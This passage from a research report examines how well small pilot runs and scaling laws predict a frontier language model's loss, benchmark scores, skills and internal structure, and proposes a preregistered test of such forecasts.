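where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. What counts is thus the product λt, and not the number of steps alone. Das and colleagues estimate that λt was 0.94 in one of their classifier settings and 4.7 in another. In the linear network, 15% of the initial difference would remain in the first case and less than 0.01% in the second. In the classifiers, the gap between scales was 17.4 points in the first case and under 1 point in the second.

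This is compatible with Kwok and colleagues' finding that Adam and weight decay made training more sensitive to its starting point. Das and colleagues averaged over ten random draws at each scale to measure whether scale has a consistent effect, while Kwok and colleagues measured whether two particular runs separate. Training can erase the effect of scale and still send each random draw to a different final network.

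Tang and colleagues offer a way to look for traces of the random draw. They studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. They trained a "teacher" to prefer a certain animal, used it to generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. They checked whether the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than control students did.

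Earlier work by Cloud and colleagues suggested that this requires shared initial weights, because imitating a teacher then pushes the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights had moved. The table shows the results for 160-million-parameter Pythia models. The last column covers only the students that beat every control.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain in probability |
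|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four figures are well above chance, so shared initial weights aren't necessary. They do seem to help a lot, whereas a shared data order did not raise the success rate. This suggests that some trace of the random initial weights remains even after 143,000 steps of training on text in a different order.

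The evidence is limited because the thousands of students came from only a handful of pretrained models, so one unusual model could shift a whole row. The pattern also did not appear in OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. Among those, 37% of students beat every control when they shared only initial weights with their teacher, 37% when they shared neither initial weights nor training text, and 48% when they shared only the text. Pairs from the same pretrained model also had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers.

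### Sorting the data

A new seed changes the order of the text, but at any point in training, shuffled runs still process roughly the same proportions of code, web pages and scientific abstracts. Sorting the text is a much more drastic change, so it gives a better idea of how much order could matter.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same set of 2,048-token sequences, either shuffled or sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. Elgaar and Amiri then fitted a five-state hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, as van der Wal and colleagues had done for their training maps.

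The 14-million-parameter runs went through the same sequence of states whether or not the text was sorted, but sorting changed how long they spent in each one. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one of the middle states, and the other two sorting methods lengthened the state after it.

This is weak evidence that the order of the stages is robust. Elgaar and Amiri fitted a single hidden Markov model to all the orderings, and every run had the same architecture and learning-rate schedule. As with the PolyPythias maps, the states may only divide up a steady drift in the weights, which could look the same for any text.

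Individual skills were more sensitive to order. Averaged over model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Most sizes had only one run per ordering, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Sorting also changed when each kind of source appeared. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more code near the beginning and more web text near the end, so its effects can't be attributed to word frequency alone.

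Sorting the text also affected the late decline of small models, which is so regular in shuffled Pythia runs that it looks like a fixed stage. With shuffled text, the output layers of models up to 160 million parameters came to rely heavily on a few directions late in training, a sign of the saturation that van der Wal and colleagues blame for the decline. All three sorted orders largely prevented this. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order in a small model, the output layer still did better than with shuffled text, but the late gain in accuracy disappeared. At 410 million parameters, the output layers were almost the same with every order.

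## Whether pilot runs can predict a single frontier run

Developers usually train a frontier model only once, because the run costs too much to repeat. They get one outcome from one set of initial weights and one data order, so they rely on much cheaper pilot runs for most of their planning. Final loss is the easiest thing to predict from these pilots, benchmark scores are harder, and the onset of a particular skill and the structure that the network will form are the hardest.

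### Final loss

Developers forecast loss with a scaling law, a curve fitted to the final losses of several small models. A common form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α,

where C is the training compute, E is the loss that remains with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants. After fitting the curve, the developer reads off its value at the compute planned for the large run.

Biderman and colleagues describe such forecasts as routine and reasonably accurate. Labs use them to plan runs and notice early when a run has gone wrong. Properly scaled runs also have loss curves of the same shape, so developers can check a run against that shape throughout training. Held and the Marin Community forecast far beyond their pilot runs, judging by the title of a 2026 report cited in *Meta Models* (2026), *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300× past the fit*.

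The main weakness is that small runs barely constrain E. Suppose the true curve has E = 1.7 and α = 0.1, and three pilots with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 2.700, 2.494 and 2.331. A curve with E = 1.5 and α = 0.08 also passes through the first and last points and misses the middle one by only 0.004, which a little seed noise could hide. At 10,000 units, the true curve gives a loss of 2.098 and the other 2.075. That 1% error is small for a loss forecast, but it can mean a considerable difference in what the model can do.

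### Benchmark scores

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested a common way to forecast benchmark scores. It predicts the loss as above, then converts it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − m))).

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above b, m is the loss at which it has made half of that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. With b = 25%, a = 75 points, m = 2.1 and k = −10, the two losses in the example above correspond to accuracies of 63% and 67%, so the 1% error in loss becomes a four-point error in accuracy.

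Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went straight from compute to accuracy. When they kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, the logarithm of accuracy followed a power law on several popular tests:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α.

If a model scores 50% and the negative log of the score halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, models trained with 100 and 10,000 times as much compute will score 71% and 84%. This method extrapolated better than the two-step one, at least for models with up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens.

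No single formula fits every test, since accuracy sometimes levels off or falls as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trained a network to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tests, the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. A low average doesn't rule out large misses, though, since a method that was off by 1 point on 64 tests and by 34 points on the other two would have an average error of 2 points.

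Biderman and colleagues also list a 2026 paper by Held and colleagues among the successes in forecasting some benchmarks.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest scores that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. From about 7,000 checkpoints dated 2022 to 2026, they fitted an upper limit to the older ones and tested it on the newer ones. On four of six benchmarks the limit still held, and the share of newer models within it was less than 2% off the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. A developer can use such a limit to see what the best recent models achieve with the same compute, but a particular run may fall well short of it.

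### Choosing between two recipes

A pilot can be useful without predicting a score, because the developer often only needs to know which of two options is better. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether pilots can identify the better of two collections of training text. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They counted a collection as the better of a pair if its 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score across ten multiple-choice tests and the three seeds.

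Ranking the collections by their results at 150 million parameters picked the better collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a pilot of this size needs about 2% of the large run's compute. None of eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes made better decisions for the same compute.

Results on some tests were much easier to predict than on others. Predicting results on the ARC Easy science questions took 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. Predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guessing until the researchers used checkpoints from the target runs.

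Small models often gave more useful results when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. If better training text raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.20 while a wrong answer stays at 0.30, the model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't show the improvement. With such measures, over 80% of the decisions based on very small pilots were correct on several tests, including MMLU. These pilots used 0.01% of the target compute, about as much as a 10-million-parameter run.

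Chance limits how well any pilot can do on this task. For some text collections, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points on most tests. If one collection is truly better by 1 point on a test with that much noise, comparing a single run of each will identify the better one 64% of the time, and comparing averages over three seeds will do so 73% of the time. Some of the pilots' apparent mistakes may therefore come from errors in the ranking used to judge them.

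Earlier researchers found that briefly training a model on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, makes later training on text more efficient. Their models had at most 1 billion parameters and were usually trained on less than 2 billion tokens of text. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recommendation from these small runs holds in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

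The benefit persisted in the larger runs. It averaged 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, and stayed positive at 7 billion. Nearly every configuration had only one run, so any single result could be luck. But scores rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of size and text at the three smaller sizes, which would happen 2% of the time if the method had no effect and the comparisons were independent.

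### Single skills and internal structure

Forecasts for a single skill are much less developed. Batch size and text length predict when induction heads form, and in one family of models, several skills began to improve at the same loss. A developer could not have used either result to predict when a particular Pythia run would learn to copy a string of numbers, because seeds of the same size learned this at widely different steps.

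The early part of the large run may predict its outcome better than any smaller model can. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained checkpoints of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it would memorize by the end of training. Unlike a smaller pilot, the checkpoints are the same size as the finished model and started from the same initial weights. Even so, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorize.

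Such forecasts may also come too late to be very useful. For example, the training maps of the Pythia runs reliably predicted final accuracy only after 84% of training.

Pilot runs are much better for predicting what a model's internal components will do than where they will be. A developer can be confident that a large language model will form induction heads, and can expect previous-token heads to appear early in training. But the layer containing the strongest previous-token head can depend on the seed, even among models of the same size.

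Researchers can also predict a result correctly from small runs but be wrong about its cause. Earlier researchers thought training on brackets helped because it prepared a model for the grammar of natural language. In the larger runs, Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent relation between grammar scores and the benchmark gains. Benchmark scores improved only with artificial tasks that made the model better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text. Someone who had relied on the pilots to design a new artificial task for teaching grammar might have got no benefit from it.

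### What repeated pilots reveal about one run

Even if ten pilots out of ten acquire a skill, as the larger Pythia models did with copying, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. In general, the highest failure rate compatible with n successes and no failures, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Pilots, all successful | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
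| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits apply only to the size and recipe of the pilots. A larger model may be more likely to succeed, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. But in their counting experiments, the success rate fell with size before it rose, so a developer can't assume the limit for small models also holds for a large one.

Scores are also hard to predict from a few pilots. If ten pilots have a standard deviation of 2 points and their scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for one more run of the same kind is the pilots' mean plus or minus 4.7 points. With three pilots and the same standard deviation, it is plus or minus 9.9 points, because three runs give a very poor estimate of the spread. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models in 2024, which is an unusually large sample for that size. Even with ten runs, the true standard deviation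 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one.

When outcomes are bimodal, a forecast has to give the probability of each outcome. Suppose 70% of runs learn a skill and score 90%, while the rest score 0. The right forecast for a single run is a 70% chance of about 90% and a 30% chance of about 0. A developer who instead forecasts the mean score, 63%, will be off by either 27 or 63 points.

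A single frontier run can hardly test that 70% forecast. A failure would be unsurprising, since it has a 30% chance, and a success would also fit a forecast of 50% or 95%. Checking whether the probabilities are accurate requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes, for different skills or for several runs.

The frontier run may not follow the pilots' recipe throughout, because developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike, as they did in *K2-Horizon*. These restarts make a good outcome more likely, but developers can't estimate by how much from pilots that ran without intervention.

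### When the recipe changes

Everything so far assumes that the large run uses the same recipe as the pilots. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how far a change of recipe can move the curve. They trained small models with the publicly known methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. With the same amount of compute, better text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better models and training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, a curve fitted to the 2019 recipe would overestimate the compute needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

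Data from frontier models became available in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

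*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Over the nine months after the break, the old line would predict a fall of about 0.017, while the new one gives 0.117. The difference equals more than four years of progress at the old rate.

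This shows that extrapolating from past release dates can fail badly, but it doesn't refute scaling laws, which relate loss to compute. With a fixed recipe and steady growth in compute, the gap between the loss and E shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the loss falls by less each year. A sudden acceleration therefore requires faster growth in compute, a better recipe or a change in how the developer measures loss.

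A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a combination of the first two. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of research and trained several larger models in quick succession. The timing fits, but this can't be confirmed from OpenAI's figures, which don't show how much compute each model used.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lay on the curve fitted to the older ones, OpenAI could have predicted their losses from its earlier runs. If they lay well below the curve, the recipe must have improved, and OpenAI would have needed new pilot runs. It presumably ran them, so its own forecasts may have been accurate even though the public trend was misleading.

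OpenAI's method of measuring loss could also have distorted the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If each token holds 3% more text, a model that predicts the text equally well has a 3% higher loss per token, for example 0.94 instead of 0.91. The change came well before 2026, so it can't have caused the later acceleration, but it could have made earlier progress look slower than it was. The test sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

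### What a forecast of loss leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss covers only the first part of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

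The table shows OpenAI's losses next to the models' scores on a capability index that Anthropic used, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140. A developer would need separate reinforcement learning pilots to forecast differences like these.

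Loss can also improve faster than capabilities do. The two capability indices that METR compared with OpenAI's losses show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason before they answer, while loss measures only next-token prediction.

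A loss forecast does not show which skills will appear. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but is vague about what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the old one. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

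Pachocki acknowledges several of these limits. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the four difficulties he raises with using loss as a shared limit: labs can't easily compare their figures, loss isn't tied to tests of what a model can do, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, E. A model with a loss of 0.70 has nearly finished learning to predict this kind of code if E is 0.65, but has a long way to go if E is 0.3.

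### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by what researchers can do with their knowledge of training. They name three abilities, each more demanding than the last:

- **Predict** how a model will turn out from the way it is trained. The forecast has to come before the end of the run, and preferably before the start.
- **Intervene** in a run that is heading somewhere undesirable, while training is still going on.
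- **Design** a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance.

By this standard, the field can predict loss and some benchmark scores. Researchers can intervene in a few cases. In one example, cited by Biderman and colleagues, Chen and colleagues changed when a language model developed an internal representation of sentence structure and confirmed that the representation led to the model's later gains in grammar. Returning to a checkpoint after a loss spike is also an intervention, but a developer can do that without knowing what caused the spike.

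Designing a model to have chosen properties is further off, even when those properties look simple. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in official employment statistics. Training on images with the same proportions isn't enough, and no known training method gives that result.

They also warn that someone can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it. This matters most when the training recipe changes, because a fitted curve gives no way to tell whether it will still hold with a different optimizer or training text, whereas a theory of why the loss falls should give one.

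### A test with forecasts published in advance

Part of the dispute could be settled with a preregistered test, in which researchers publish their forecasts before they train the models that will check them. It could work as follows:

1. Train 20 seeds at each of three sizes (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), with the same number of tokens per parameter.
2. Publish forecasts for a model with 7 billion parameters. These would include ranges for its loss and average benchmark score and, for each of 100 skills, the probability that a run acquires it and a range for its onset. For a few types of attention head, the researchers would also predict the layer.
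3. Train ten seeds of the 7-billion-parameter model without intervening in any of them, and save checkpoints often.
4. Compare the forecasts with all ten runs.

With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so all 60 pilots together would use about half as much compute as one of the large runs. The ten large runs would take a lot of compute, but Madaan and colleagues have already trained ten models of this size.

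The researchers could score their skill forecasts with the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the run acquires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. To show that they can extrapolate, the researchers would also have to beat a forecast that copies each skill's success rate at 1 billion parameters.

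A single large run would be a poor test even with 100 skills, because a run that goes badly may miss many of them at once. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.1, the share of skills acquired in one run is as uncertain as it would be with nine independent skills. Ten large runs with different seeds would greatly reduce this problem and show how much large runs differ from each other.

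If development is largely repeatable, nearly every skill should appear in all ten runs or in none, and those that appear should do so at about the same point in training each time. If particular skills arise by chance, a good number of them should appear in some runs and not others, and the best forecasts for these should be probabilities well away from 0 and 1. If only the general form of the solution is fixed, the predicted types of head should appear in every run, but often not in the predicted layers.

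Pilot runs may well predict some skills better than others, so the researchers should publish the results for each skill as well as the average. They could then train five more large models with a different optimizer, such as Muon instead of Adam, and score the original forecasts against those too. This would show which forecasts hold only for the pilots' training recipe.
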